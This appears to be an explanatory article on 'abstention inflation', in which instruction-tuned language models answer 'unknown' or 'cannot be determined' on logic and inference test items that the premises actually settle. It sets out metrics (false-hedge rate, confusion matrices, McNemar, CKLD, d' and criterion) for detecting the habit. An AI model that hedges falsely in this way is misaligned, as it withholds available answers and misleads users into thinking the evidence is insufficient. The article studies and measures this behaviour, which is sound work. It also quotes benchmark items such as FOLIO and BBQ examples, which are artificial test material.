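# Why instruction-tuned language models over-select "cannot be determined", and how to detect it

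## Instruction tuning and the answer "cannot be determined"

Many tests of reasoning give a language model some premises and a statement, and ask whether the premises make the statement true, make it false, or leave it open. The third answer, which may be worded as "unknown", "neutral", "cannot be inferred" or "not enough information", is an *uncertainty option*. Some models choose it even when the premises settle the question. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this habit "abstention inflation" in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, and trace it to instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests.

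A small logic item shows when each answer is right. The statement to judge is "Ada reads music".

| Premises | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Every cellist in the orchestra reads music. Ada is a cellist in the orchestra. | True |
| No cellist in the orchestra reads music. Ada is a cellist in the orchestra. | False |
| Every cellist in the orchestra reads music. Ada plays in the orchestra. | Unknown |

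The last set of premises allows Ada to be a cellist, in which case she reads music, or a drummer who plays by ear. An item is *determinate* if its correct answer is "true" or "false", and *undetermined* if its correct answer is "unknown". An item's *gold label* is the answer that the dataset counts as correct.

### When the premises are silent

Someone who took those premises for the orchestra's complete records could object to the "unknown" and conclude that Ada doesn't read music, because the records don't show that she does. This is the closed-world reading, and it is sensible for some records. For example, a passenger whose name is missing from the passenger list is not on the flight. On the open-world reading, a statement is false only if the premises contradict it.

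*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) contains both closed-world and open-world logic puzzles. In the closed-world puzzles, any fact that the rules cannot prove counts as false, so the only answers are true and false. "Ada does not read music" would be true there because there is no evidence that she does. The open-world puzzles add a third answer, Unknown.

The correct answer can therefore differ even when the facts are the same. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a piece of software, Service F, that has passed its unit tests. A rule allows a service to go into production if it has passed its tests and has deployment approval, but the record doesn't mention approval. The question is whether Service F may go into production. The labelling procedure first applies the rules until no new facts appear. If the target statement is among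 the results, the label is "true". If the record explicitly denies the target, the label is "false". If neither holds, the label is "unknown" under an open-world reading and "false" under a closed-world one. A mixed rule, the local closed world, closes only the kinds of fact that the prompt lists as complete and leaves the rest open.

A model that answers "unknown" where the gold label is "false" may therefore have reasoned correctly under the wrong rule. Belardinelli and colleagues state the rule in every prompt, so such an answer can't be excused on the grounds that the model wasn't told which rule to use. Any test in which "unknown" is sometimes correct must use the open-world reading for at least some items, because "unknown" is never correct in a fully closed world.

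### Four things the same words can mean

Outside a logic test, an assistant may produce "I can't determine that" in at least four situations:

- The premises leave the question open. Ada plays in the orchestra, and nothing reveals her instrument.
- The model lacks the knowledge. A user asks who conducted the orchestra in 1931; the answer exists, but the model never learned it.
- The model is unsure of its own reasoning. Whether Ada reads music follows from nine rules chained together, and the model loses the thread at the sixth.
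- The model declines for safety reasons. A user asks how to get past the alarm on the instrument store.

Researchers call withholding a definite answer in any of these cases *abstention*. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes an ideal system that weighs three quantities, each between 0 and 1: *a*(*x*), how answerable the question *x* is; *c*(*x*, *y*), the model's confidence in its answer *y*; and *h*, how well the question and answer fit human values. The system abstains completely if any quantity is 0 and answers if all are 1. For values in between, the designer chooses how to combine them, and the system may abstain in part, for instance by offering a guess with a warning.

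That is a reasonable design for a chatbot, but the gold label in a logic test depends only on *a*(*x*), whether the premises settle the statement. Low confidence and concern about harm don't affect it. The survey's scheme also groups missing knowledge and unreliable reasoning under confidence. It is useful to separate them for a logic test, because the premises are supposed to supply all the knowledge the question needs. When a model hedges on an item whose premises do settle the statement, the cause is usually a problem with its reasoning or a tendency to hedge that has little to do with the item.

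"Cannot be determined" is a claim about the premises. On a determinate item the claim is false, so the answer is marked wrong even if the model chose it because it got lost. "I couldn't work this out" would be an honest report, but on a test with three options the model can give that report only by choosing the false answer. Ling and colleagues also distinguish a problem that is objectively unanswerable from a model that is incapable of solving it, and they point out that the two look identical in training data because both end in abstention.

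Refusals on safety grounds are easier to set aside. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, does not focus on them. It sorts the other cases into six scenarios: no known answer, a false premise, news that postdates the model's training, matters of opinion, missing context, and unclear intent. An undetermined logic item is closest to missing context, because one more premise would make it answerable.

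### Tests that offer the option

Logic datasets come nearest to the example of Ada. For *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) had students and researchers write short stories, each with conclusions to be judged true, false or unknown. The dataset has about 1,430 conclusions for 487 sets of premises. The writers also translated everything into formal logic so that an inference engine could check the labels. One story lists the six types of wild turkey, adds that Tom is a wild turkey, and rules out every type except Ocellated for him. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is therefore true, and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is false. "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown because the story never mentions Joey.

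FLD (Formal Logic Deduction) goes further in removing everything except logic. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that builds a proof at random and fills it with arbitrary content, giving premises such as "If an earthquake occurs, then the year ends". The program also adds irrelevant facts that resemble the relevant ones in form. It makes undetermined items by randomly deleting some of the facts the proof depends on. Knowledge of earthquakes or calendars doesn't help with these items, so a lack of world knowledge can't explain why a model answers "cannot be determined" when the answer is determinate.

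Natural language inference is a looser task, which is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the SNLI corpus of some 570,000 sentence pairs by showing workers a photo caption and asking them to write a second caption of each kind. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" must be true, "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true.

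Workers had instructions to use their knowledge of the world as well as the caption, which left room for them to disagree. Five annotators compared "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" with "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella"; three chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. A gold label of "neutral" in this corpus is a majority vote, so it is weaker evidence that the answer cannot be determined than the same label from a logic engine.

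Fact-checking datasets label each claim as supported, refuted, or not settled by a body of evidence. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators check 185,445 claims against Wikipedia and told them to err on the side of caution. If the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer, an annotator should choose "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships. This applies the open-world reading to everyday text, though many sensible people would have marked the claim as refuted.

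How the undetermined items are constructed also matters. FEVER records no evidence for claims labelled "not enough info", so Thorne and colleagues had to supply some before training a model to recognise such claims. They paired each claim with either a sentence from the closest Wikipedia page or a random sentence from all of Wikipedia. A random sentence is usually about something else, so a model can learn to spot the change of subject without learning what it takes to establish a claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) argues that the construction method silently determines what a fact-checking model learns, and recommends that researchers report the method alongside the score.

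*BBQ*, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), uses the uncertainty option to detect stereotyping. Each scene has two versions. In the shorter version of one scene, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The scene gives no clue, so the correct answer is "unknown". The longer version adds that the 22-year-old held back because they couldn't remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the correct answer. The dataset rotates ten wordings of the uncertainty option, including "not known" and "cannot be determined", so that results don't depend on a single wording.

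These tests differ in how often the uncertainty option is correct. An option's *gold share* is the proportion of items that have it as their gold label.

| Test | Definite answers | Uncertainty option | What fixes the gold label | Gold share of the uncertainty option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, test set | true, false | unknown | annotators, with a logic engine as check | 27% (61 of 226) |
| FLD | proved, disproved | unknown | the generating program | whatever its user chooses |
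| SNLI | entailment, contradiction | neutral | at least three of five annotators, for validated pairs | about a third |
| FEVER, test set | supported, refuted | not enough info | annotators | a third |
| BBQ | the two people in the scene | ten wordings | the template's design | half |

The share can vary even within a dataset. In FEVER's training data it is about 25%, against a third in the test set.

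### From base model to assistant

A language model goes through several rounds of training before it is given such a test. It begins as a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. The model produces the right name but has not been trained to give only the answer.

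*Instruction tuning*, in the strict sense, is further supervised training on examples of requests paired with good responses. Lambert says this stage teaches format and lays the base for following instructions. If the examples include responses such as "there is not enough information to say", the model learns to give those too.

*Preference training* usually comes next. People, or models used in their place, compare responses, and the training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. In one common method, a second model is first trained to predict the preferences, and its scores then guide the training. Lambert regards this stage as largely about style and hard-to-quantify tastes. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* instead gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics or coding, and reinforces the attempts that pass.

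Kirichenko and colleagues describe the typical pipeline as running through these stages in order, from supervised tuning to verifiable rewards. A finished assistant that people call "instruction-tuned" has therefore often been through all of them, and any difference from its base model could come from one stage or a combination. Some developers release models that make it possible to study the stages separately. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes RL-Zero versions, made by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to the base model, without supervised tuning first.

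### Two errors and what they cost

Suppose a test contains 30 true, 30 false and 30 unknown items like those in the example of Ada. A model answers "unknown" on 27 of the undetermined items and on 18 of the 60 determinate (true or false) ones. Its *predicted share* of the uncertainty option is 45 out of 90, or 50%, while the gold share is 30 out of 90, or 33%. *Over-selection* means that the predicted share is above the gold share, here by about 17 percentage points. The *false-hedge rate* is the proportion of determinate items on which the model chooses the uncertainty option, here 18 out of 60, or 30%. The *hit rate* is the same proportion for undetermined items, here 27 out of 30, or 90%, with the model giving an unsupported definite answer on the other three.

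Ling and colleagues directly measure the false-hedge rate, which they call "Abs Rate". Their main samples from FOLIO and FLD contain only true and false items, 250 of each, so every "unknown" answer is a mistake.

A false hedge deprives the user of an available answer. It also wrongly suggests that the evidence is insufficient, so the user goes looking for more. Belardinelli and colleagues turned their puzzles into decisions to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the record was complete and the right decision was to deny, five of the six models they tested asked for more information in at least a fifth of cases.

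An unsupported definite answer can do more direct harm. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so a model that gives a number has made up the weight. In BBQ's book club example, a model that names the 78-year-old as the forgetful one applies a stereotype to a particular person without evidence and reinforces that stereotype.

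Which error is worse depends on the use. Answering a question about the dog's weight takes the owner a few seconds, while a wrong dose could harm the dog. But if a team keeps a complete list of approvals and Service F isn't on it, the team gains nothing when a model asks whether Service F has one.

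## Comparing how often the option is chosen with how often it is correct

The simplest check for over-selection is to take the share of items on which the model chooses the uncertainty option and subtract the share on which that option is correct. This requires only the model's answers and the answer key. The difference is easy to misread, because a model can choose the option exactly as often as it is correct but on the wrong items.

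*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) includes counts that show a clear case of over-selection. The paper mainly presents a benchmark of whether a model can translate formal logic into English and back without changing the meaning. For comparison, the team also ran 16 language models on FOLIO, with a prompt that called the third answer "uncertain" instead of "unknown". Each model reasoned step by step before answering, and the team ran the whole test five times. The most complete set of answers has 5,005 entries, five times 1,001, so each item apparently counts five times.

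The table shows the counts for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship. These results are from 2024 and are a poor guide to current models, but the calculation is still valid.

| Model and gold label | Answered true | Answered false | Answered uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: true | 1,301 | 205 | 412 | 1,918 |
| Mistral: false | 200 | 717 | 508 | 1,425 |
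| Mistral: uncertain | 525 | 387 | 691 | 1,603 |
| Mistral: all items | 2,026 | 1,309 | 1,611 | 4,946 |
| GPT-4o: true | 1,667 | 125 | 147 | 1,939 |
| GPT-4o: false | 178 | 1,133 | 131 | 1,442 |
| GPT-4o: uncertain | 246 | 419 | 952 | 1,617 |
| GPT-4o: all items | 2,091 | 1,677 | 1,230 | 4,998 |

A table like this, with gold labels down the side and answers across the top, is a *confusion matrix*. The totals on the right give the gold shares, and those along the bottom give the predicted shares. Mistral chose "uncertain" 1,611 times, and "uncertain" was the correct answer 1,603 times. The predicted share is 32.6% and the gold share is 32.4%, a difference of +0.2 percentage points, which looks almost perfect.

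Of Mistral's 1,611 "uncertain" answers, 920 were on determinate items, so more than half were wrong. Its false-hedge rate was 920 out of 3,343, or 27.5%. It also gave a definite answer on 912 of the 1,603 undetermined items. Because the two kinds of error happened to be almost equally common, they nearly cancelled out in the subtraction, leaving a difference of only 8 between how often Mistral chose "uncertain" and how often it was correct.

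GPT-4o chose "cannot be determined" 1,230 times, while that option was correct for 1,617 items, a difference of −7.7 points. This difference is much worse than Mistral's, but GPT-4o made fewer errors of both kinds. It chose the option on only 8.2% of determinate items, and it recognised 59% of the undetermined ones, compared with Mistral's 43%.

### Why the errors cancel

Call a definite answer on an undetermined item a *miss*. The miss rate is then 100% minus the hit rate. A model chooses the uncertainty option on every false hedge and on every undetermined item that it doesn't miss:

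> times chosen = false hedges + undetermined items − misses

The number of times the option is correct is just the number of undetermined items. Subtracting it from both sides leaves false hedges minus misses. Dividing by the number of items in the test, and writing each count as a rate times the size of its group, gives the identity:

> predicted share − gold share = (share of determinate items × false-hedge rate) − (share of undetermined items × miss rate)

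In the earlier 90-item example, the first term is two thirds of 30%, or 20 points, and the second is one third of 10%, or 3.3 points. The difference is 16.7 points, which matches the over-selection found by counting. For Mistral on FOLIO the two terms are 18.6 and 18.4 points, and for GPT-4o they are 5.6 and 13.3.

The mix of items appears in both terms, so the same model can over-select on one test and under-select on another without any change in its behaviour. Suppose the two models kept their FOLIO error rates on tests with other proportions of undetermined items:

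| Gold share of the uncertainty option | Mistral: difference in points | GPT-4o: difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +27.5 | +8.2 |
| 10% | +19.1 | +3.3 |
| 32% (FOLIO as run) | +0.2 | −7.7 |
| 50% | −14.7 | −16.5 |

The difference is zero when the gold share equals the false-hedge rate divided by the sum of the false-hedge rate and the miss rate. That point is 16.7% for GPT-4o and 32.6% for Mistral, which happens to be almost exactly FOLIO's gold share. The projection assumes that the added items are about as hard as the old ones, which would need checking for any real test.

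On a test with only determinate items, any model that ever chooses "cannot be determined" over-selects it, and the amount of over-selection equals the false-hedge rate. The main samples in the study of abstention inflation have this form. On a test with only undetermined items, over-selection is impossible. The gap between how often the option is chosen and how often it is correct on a test like BBQ, where it is correct half the time, therefore can't be compared with the gap on FOLIO without the two error rates for each test.

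Karia and colleagues also gave the models the same stories in logical notation instead of English. GPT-4o-mini under-selected "uncertain" by 5.9 points in English but over-selected it by 1.4 in notation. Its false-hedge rate rose from 13% to 21% and its miss rate fell from 46% to 40%, so it chose "uncertain" more often whether or not that was correct. The criterion (c) is meant to separate this kind of shift from sensitivity (d'). Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, an IBM model, shifted in the opposite direction, from +3.7 points in English to −1.6 in notation.

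On the English stories, 11 of the 16 models chose "uncertain" less often than it was correct. The other 5 chose it too often, and Granite had the largest excess, at 3.7 points.

### Comparing all the options at once

The signed difference covers only one option. An excess on one option always means a shortfall among the others, and it can matter which. The *total variation distance* covers all the options. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted and gold shares, which equals the fraction of answers that would have to move to a different option for the shares to match. Mistral chose "true" 2.2 points too often, "false" 2.3 points too rarely and "uncertain" 0.2 points too often, so its distance is 2.3 points. GPT-4o's distance is 7.7 points, because it chose "uncertain" 7.7 points too rarely and the two definite answers too often by the same total.

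A second summary comes from Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, who study models that favour certain answer letters. Their *choice Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or CKLD, is

> CKLD = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the gold share of option *i*, *q*ᵢ is its predicted share, and the sum runs over all the options. It is zero when every predicted share equals its gold share and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, Mistral's value on FOLIO is 0.0016 and GPT-4o's is 0.016.

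CKLD is never negative, so it can't distinguish too much hedging from too little. It becomes infinite if the model never chooses an option that is sometimes correct, which can easily happen on a three-option test. The total variation distance always stays finite. Swapping *p* and *q* can also change the value of CKLD, so the order needs to be stated.

Choi and colleagues proposed CKLD because older measures ignore how often each option is correct. One older measure, the relative standard deviation, compares the model's accuracy across items grouped by their correct option. In a simulation with four options, they had a model answer correctly half the time and guess the rest. When A was correct on 55% of items, the relative standard deviation was lowest for a model that chose A for a quarter of its guesses, while CKLD was lowest for one that chose A for 55% of its guesses.

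They count this in CKLD's favour, but it also has a drawback for detecting a preference. A model with no preference that spreads its guesses evenly would answer A on 40% of all items, although A is correct on 55%, so its CKLD would be about 0.05. This problem rarely arises with letters, because correct answers are usually spread almost evenly across them. An uncertainty option can be correct on anywhere from none of the items to half or more, so some mismatch is to be expected from any model that sometimes guesses.

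Two standard tests show whether a mismatch is larger than chance would produce. *McNemar's test* deals with a single option. If the predicted and gold shares were equal apart from chance, false hedges and misses would be equally likely, so the test compares their numbers:

> (false hedges − misses)² / (false hedges + misses)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Mistral's is 0.03 and GPT-4o's is 159.

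The *Stuart-Maxwell test* does the same for all the options together. It takes the list **d** of differences between predicted and gold counts, omitting one option because its difference follows from the rest, and computes **d**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**d**. The matrix **S** estimates how much the differences vary by chance. Its diagonal entry for each option is the gold count plus the predicted count, minus twice the number of correct answers for that option. Its entry for each pair of options is minus the number of times the model confused them, in either direction. With three options, the 5% threshold is 5.99. GPT-4o scores 159 again. Mistral scores 14.6, above the threshold although its McNemar value is close to zero, because this test also includes its excess of "true" answers and shortage of "false" ones.

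Both tests assume that answers are independent, but five runs on the same item are not independent. If a model gave the same answer all five times, each statistic should be a fifth as large. GPT-4o's would still be about 32, but Mistral's Stuart-Maxwell value would fall to 2.9, below the threshold, so its apparent preference for "true" could be due to chance. Using one run per item avoids the problem, as does resampling whole items with all their runs. For FOLIO, resampling whole stories is even better because several conclusions share one set of premises.

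A low McNemar value is no evidence that a model hedges well. Mistral passes the test with 1,832 errors that involve the uncertainty option.

### What accuracy can hide

Accuracy limits how far the distribution of a model's answers can differ from the distribution of correct answers. Each wrong answer takes one from the count of the correct option and adds one to another, so the total variation distance between the two distributions can't exceed the error rate. A model that is 95% accurate has a mismatch of at most 5 percentage points. But even a small mismatch may include every undetermined item. If 9% of the items in a test are undetermined, a model that never chooses "unknown" can still score 91%.

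In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) set out to expose this gap between accuracy and the distribution of answers. They tested five models under several kinds of prompt on 600 items from FLD and 640 from FOLIO, with "unknown" the correct answer for half of them. In each case, they compared how often the model chose each option with how often that option was correct. They also reported accuracy separately for items with a definite answer and items whose correct answer was "unknown".

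GPT-3.5-turbo's overall accuracy was 50.00% under two different prompts. With a worked example in the prompt, it answered 99.38% of the definite items correctly and 0.63% of the unknown ones. It almost never chose "unknown", under-selecting it by about 49 points. When the prompt suggested an answer, it chose "unknown" for every item, so it answered all of the unknown items correctly and none of the definite ones, an over-selection of 50 points. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction, but by less. Its overall accuracy was 56.12% with the worked example and 56.92% with the suggestion, while its accuracy on unknown items rose from 31.50% to 93.24%.

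These prompts are extreme, and a model that follows a hint isn't necessarily biased without one. The plain prompt gave less lopsided but still uneven results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 86% of the unknown items and 18% of the definite ones right, for an overall accuracy of 52%, while GPT-4o did better on the definite items, with 63% right against 27% of the unknown ones. Ling and colleagues combine the two accuracies in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either one is low. GPT-3.5-turbo's two overall accuracies of 50% correspond to harmonic means of 1.3% and zero.

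A model can also get a definite item wrong without hedging, for example by answering "false" when the correct answer is "true", so accuracy on definite items is not one minus the false-hedge rate. Only the full confusion matrix separates these errors from false hedges, which is a good reason to publish it.

*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the share comparison to measure bias toward particular answer letters. Its dataset has 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the regions of France, each with five options labelled A to E. It defines "option bias" as the total variation distance between the distribution of letters a model chooses and the distribution of correct letters. Among 32 open models answering without examples, option bias ranged from 2.7 to 50.9 points. Qwen3.5-9B answered 71.9% of questions correctly but had an option bias of 10.7 points, choosing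 A more often than A was correct and E less often. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less accurate, at 67.5%, but had an option bias of only 2.8 points.

One of the five options is always "Je ne sais pas" ("I don't know"), and its letter is shuffled. The option bias therefore doesn't measure hedging, because a model could choose "I don't know" on every question and still spread its answers almost evenly over the letters. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues separately report how often models chose "I don't know". EuroLLM-9B-Instruct chose it on 12% of questions and had an option bias of 5.7 points, whereas the base model Gemma-4-E2B chose it on under 2% and had an option bias of 38.3 points.

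"I don't know" is never the correct answer in CARTE, so its gold share is zero and the rate at which a model chooses it is the over-selection rate. Models with similar accuracy can have very different rates. Gemma-3-12B-IT and Luciole-8B-Instruct, a French model, both answered about 70% of questions correctly, but Gemma chose "I don't know" on 0.2% of them and Luciole on 11.4%. Luciole's higher rate isn't necessarily a sign of reasoning errors, because the questions test knowledge, and a model that doesn't know which industry dominates Oyonnax is telling the truth when it picks that option.

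### How the answer is read

Calculating any of these measures requires first sorting each response into one of the options. One common method is to let the model write its response and then search the text for the answer. Another, the *first-token readout*, uses the probability the model gives to each possible first token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes anything, and records the option with the highest probability.

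The choice of readout can change the result substantially. With the first-token readout, Choi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 52.3% and a CKLD of 0.494 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of school science questions. When they treated the model as a closed system whose probabilities they couldn't see, its accuracy on the same questions was 65.7% and its CKLD was 0.007, so nearly all of the skew had gone. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the CKLD hardly changed, but accuracy fell from 67.4% to 55.2%. They ran the second set to test a remedy for closed models, not to compare readouts, so other differences in setup may have contributed. Still, a predicted share measured from first tokens may not describe what a user of the model would see, and if a model writes out its reasoning first, the first token isn't an answer. Written answers are the right ones to count when measuring how often an assistant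 tells people that something can't be determined.

#### Probability outside the options

The first-token readout usually compares only the permitted options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives 2% to A, 1% to B, 3% to C and 94% to the word "Based", because it is about to write "Based on the premises". After rescaling, C has a probability of 50%. If C is "unknown", the model appears to favor it confidently, even though its original probability was only 3%.

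*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The prompt quotes a multiple-choice question and asks the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. The quoted question ends with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and several models began by following that instruction instead. On Qwen3-4B, the five permitted numbers typically received a combined probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The readout still produced a forecast, but averaged over three Qwen3 models, it predicted the reader's success no better than chance.

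The *option mass* is the total probability a model gives to the permitted options. Its median was below one half on all nine models that the team tested with this prompt. When the team began the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median rose above one half on all nine, and the Qwen3 models' forecasts became somewhat better than chance. Because the prompt is unusual, these results don't show how often ordinary tests go wrong, but they do show that the option mass is worth checking, which can be done without an answer key.

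Low option mass suggests that a score may be bad but doesn't prove it. Guo and colleagues also examined a software library that estimates a model's confidence by asking it whether a proposed answer is true. On one set of trivia questions, the tokens "True" and "False" together held less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet comparing the two separated right answers from wrong ones well. High option mass can also mislead. If two options start with the same token, as "not known" and "not true" would, the first token can't distinguish them, however much probability it has. So it is necessary to check that the options' first tokens differ and to look at the model's unconstrained output.

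#### Responses that match no option

Written answers can be hard to classify. A model asked who was forgetful at the book club may reply that it would rather not speculate about people. That could be an indirect way of choosing "unknown", or a refusal for another reason. Other responses are cut off, name two answers, or go off topic.

Ling and colleagues sorted responses with a list of keywords and used GPT-4o to classify those that matched no keyword. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o had to classify 35% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses, compared with 4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Claude's measured share of "unknown" responses therefore depended heavily on how GPT-4o classified its wording.

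When Karia and colleagues scored FOLIO, they classified unreadable answers as "Unknown" and marked them wrong, even on items where "unknown" was correct. That is defensible for measuring accuracy but would distort the predicted share. The published confusion matrices appear to leave these answers out, since most of the matrices total less than 5,005. Mistral's is 59 short, and counting all 59 as "uncertain" would raise its over-selection from 0.2 points to 1.0. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smallest model in the set, 499 answers are missing, and counting them the same way would raise the predicted share from 6.9% to 16.2%.

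The remedy is to give such responses their own column in the confusion matrix and compute the predicted share twice, once counting all of them as the uncertainty option and once counting none. If both shares lead to the same conclusion, the sorting rule doesn't matter much.

#### Letters and positions

Logic tests tend to list their options in the same order, with "unknown" last. A model biased toward the last option, or toward the letter C, will then look like a model biased toward hedging, and no calculation on the final counts can separate the two biases.

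The effect of position can be large. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, gave 41 models questions from 12 benchmarks, repeating each question with its options rotated until every option had appeared at every letter. On questions with at least three options, a model's accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when the correct answer was at the model's best letter than when it was at its worst.

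They compared two corrections. The first estimates how much a model favours each letter in general and divides its probabilities by that preference, which reduced the range from 16.7 points to 9.6. The second presents each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option, and picks the option with the largest product. This reduced the range to 8.2 points, and applying both corrections in turn reduced it to 5.3.

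The two corrections gave similar results but had different effects. Ok and colleagues prove that, when every option appears equally often at every position, the unevenness of a model's letter choices is the product of two numbers. The first is the *flip rate*, the fraction of questions on which the model changes its answer when the order changes. The second is how strongly those changing answers favour certain letters. Dividing out the letter preference mostly lowered the second number and left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining an order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but some of that added stability came from repeated wrong answers. The proportion of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8 points.

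For a test with three options, reversing the order isn't enough, because it moves "unknown" from last place to first but never puts it in the middle. Rotating the options puts it in all three positions and takes only one more run than reversing. Shuffling the options at random for each question, as CARTE does with "I don't know", needs fewer runs and works on average over a large test.

Neither method makes a model reason about the question if it is choosing by letter. A model that always answers A will choose "true", "false" and "unknown" once each over the three rotations. On a test of determinate items, it would have a false-hedge rate of 33% without any inclination to hedge. It would also flip on every question, so the flip rate would reveal the letter preference. An item counts as evidence of hedging only if the model picks "unknown" in all three orders although the premises settle the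 answer.

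## Separating a readiness to hedge from an inability to tell cases apart

A model may hedge falsely because it is quick to say "unknown" whenever a question looks hard, or because it can't tell questions that the premises settle from questions they leave open. The false-hedge rate can be the same in both cases, but the hit rate will differ. A model that is only quick to hedge also answers "unknown" on most of the undetermined items, whereas a model that can't tell the cases apart answers "unknown" about equally often on determined and undetermined items.

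*Signal detection theory* turns this comparison into two numbers. Psychologists developed it for experiments like those where a listener hears bursts of noise, some containing a faint tone, and reports whether each contained one. A listener who nearly always says yes detects most of the tones but also reports many that weren't there, so the number of tones detected is a poor measure of their hearing. In a logic test, an undetermined item corresponds to a burst with a tone, and choosing the uncertainty option corresponds to saying yes.

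### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each item gives the model some amount of evidence, *x*, that the item is undetermined. Within each type of item, *x* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 0 for determinate items and on a higher value, *d'*, for undetermined items. The model chooses the uncertainty option whenever *x* is above a threshold, *k*.

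Call the hit rate *H* and the false-hedge rate *F*. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A proportion *F* of the determinate items lies above the threshold, so *k* = −z(*F*). A proportion *H* of the undetermined items lies above it too, so *d'* − *k* = z(*H*). Adding the two equations gives the *sensitivity*:

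> d' = z(H) − z(F)

The *criterion* is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold:

> c = k − d'/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A *d'* of 0 means the model hedges equally often on both kinds of item. A negative *c* means it is ready to hedge, which happens exactly when the false-hedge rate is higher than the miss rate. Both numbers are calculated from rates within each kind of item, so adding undetermined items of the same difficulty to a test doesn't change them.

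| Models and test | *H* | *F* | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models pooled, FLD and FOLIO | 85.1% | 34.5% | 1.44 | −0.32 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, FOLIO | 43.1% | 27.5% | 0.42 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o, FOLIO | 58.9% | 8.2% | 1.61 | +0.58 |

The pooled rates come from Ling and colleagues, who gave each of three models 1,000 determinate and 600 undetermined items. The models distinguished the two kinds fairly well but had a low threshold for answering "unknown", so the pooled rates show a real lean toward that answer. However, the false-hedge rate ranged from 15.4% to 69.4% across the six combinations of model and dataset. On FOLIO it was at most 22.2%, and a model with that rate leans toward "unknown" only if its hit rate is above 77.8%, so the lean may come mostly from FLD. The models also ran on a partner company's servers, where Ling and colleagues say they perform very differently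 from the public versions.

Mistral's problem is different. In the FOLIO counts that Karia and colleagues published, it hedged on more than a quarter of determinate items because it could barely distinguish them from indeterminate ones. Its criterion is positive, which means it was somewhat biased against hedging.

The two numbers can also describe a change within one model. When the FOLIO stories were in logical notation instead of English, GPT-4o-mini's criterion fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 and its sensitivity from about 1.2 to 1.1, so it became more ready to hedge and slightly worse at telling the cases apart.

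### What each diagnosis implies for repair

Raising the threshold for hedging reduces false hedges but also reduces hits. If the pooled models had a neutral criterion of 0 and the same sensitivity, their false-hedge rate would fall from 34.5% to about 24%, and their hit rate would fall from 85% to 76%. On a test with equal numbers of determinate and undetermined items, the proportion they classified correctly would rise by only about one percentage point. The trade is still worthwhile for someone who considers false hedges especially harmful.

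On such an evenly mixed test, the highest proportion of correct answers that any threshold can achieve is Φ(*d'*/2), where Φ is the inverse of z. That is 76% for the pooled models and 58% for Mistral. Exceeding this limit requires better sensitivity. For example, the pooled models would need a *d'* of about 2.0 to halve their false-hedge rate without losing any hits.

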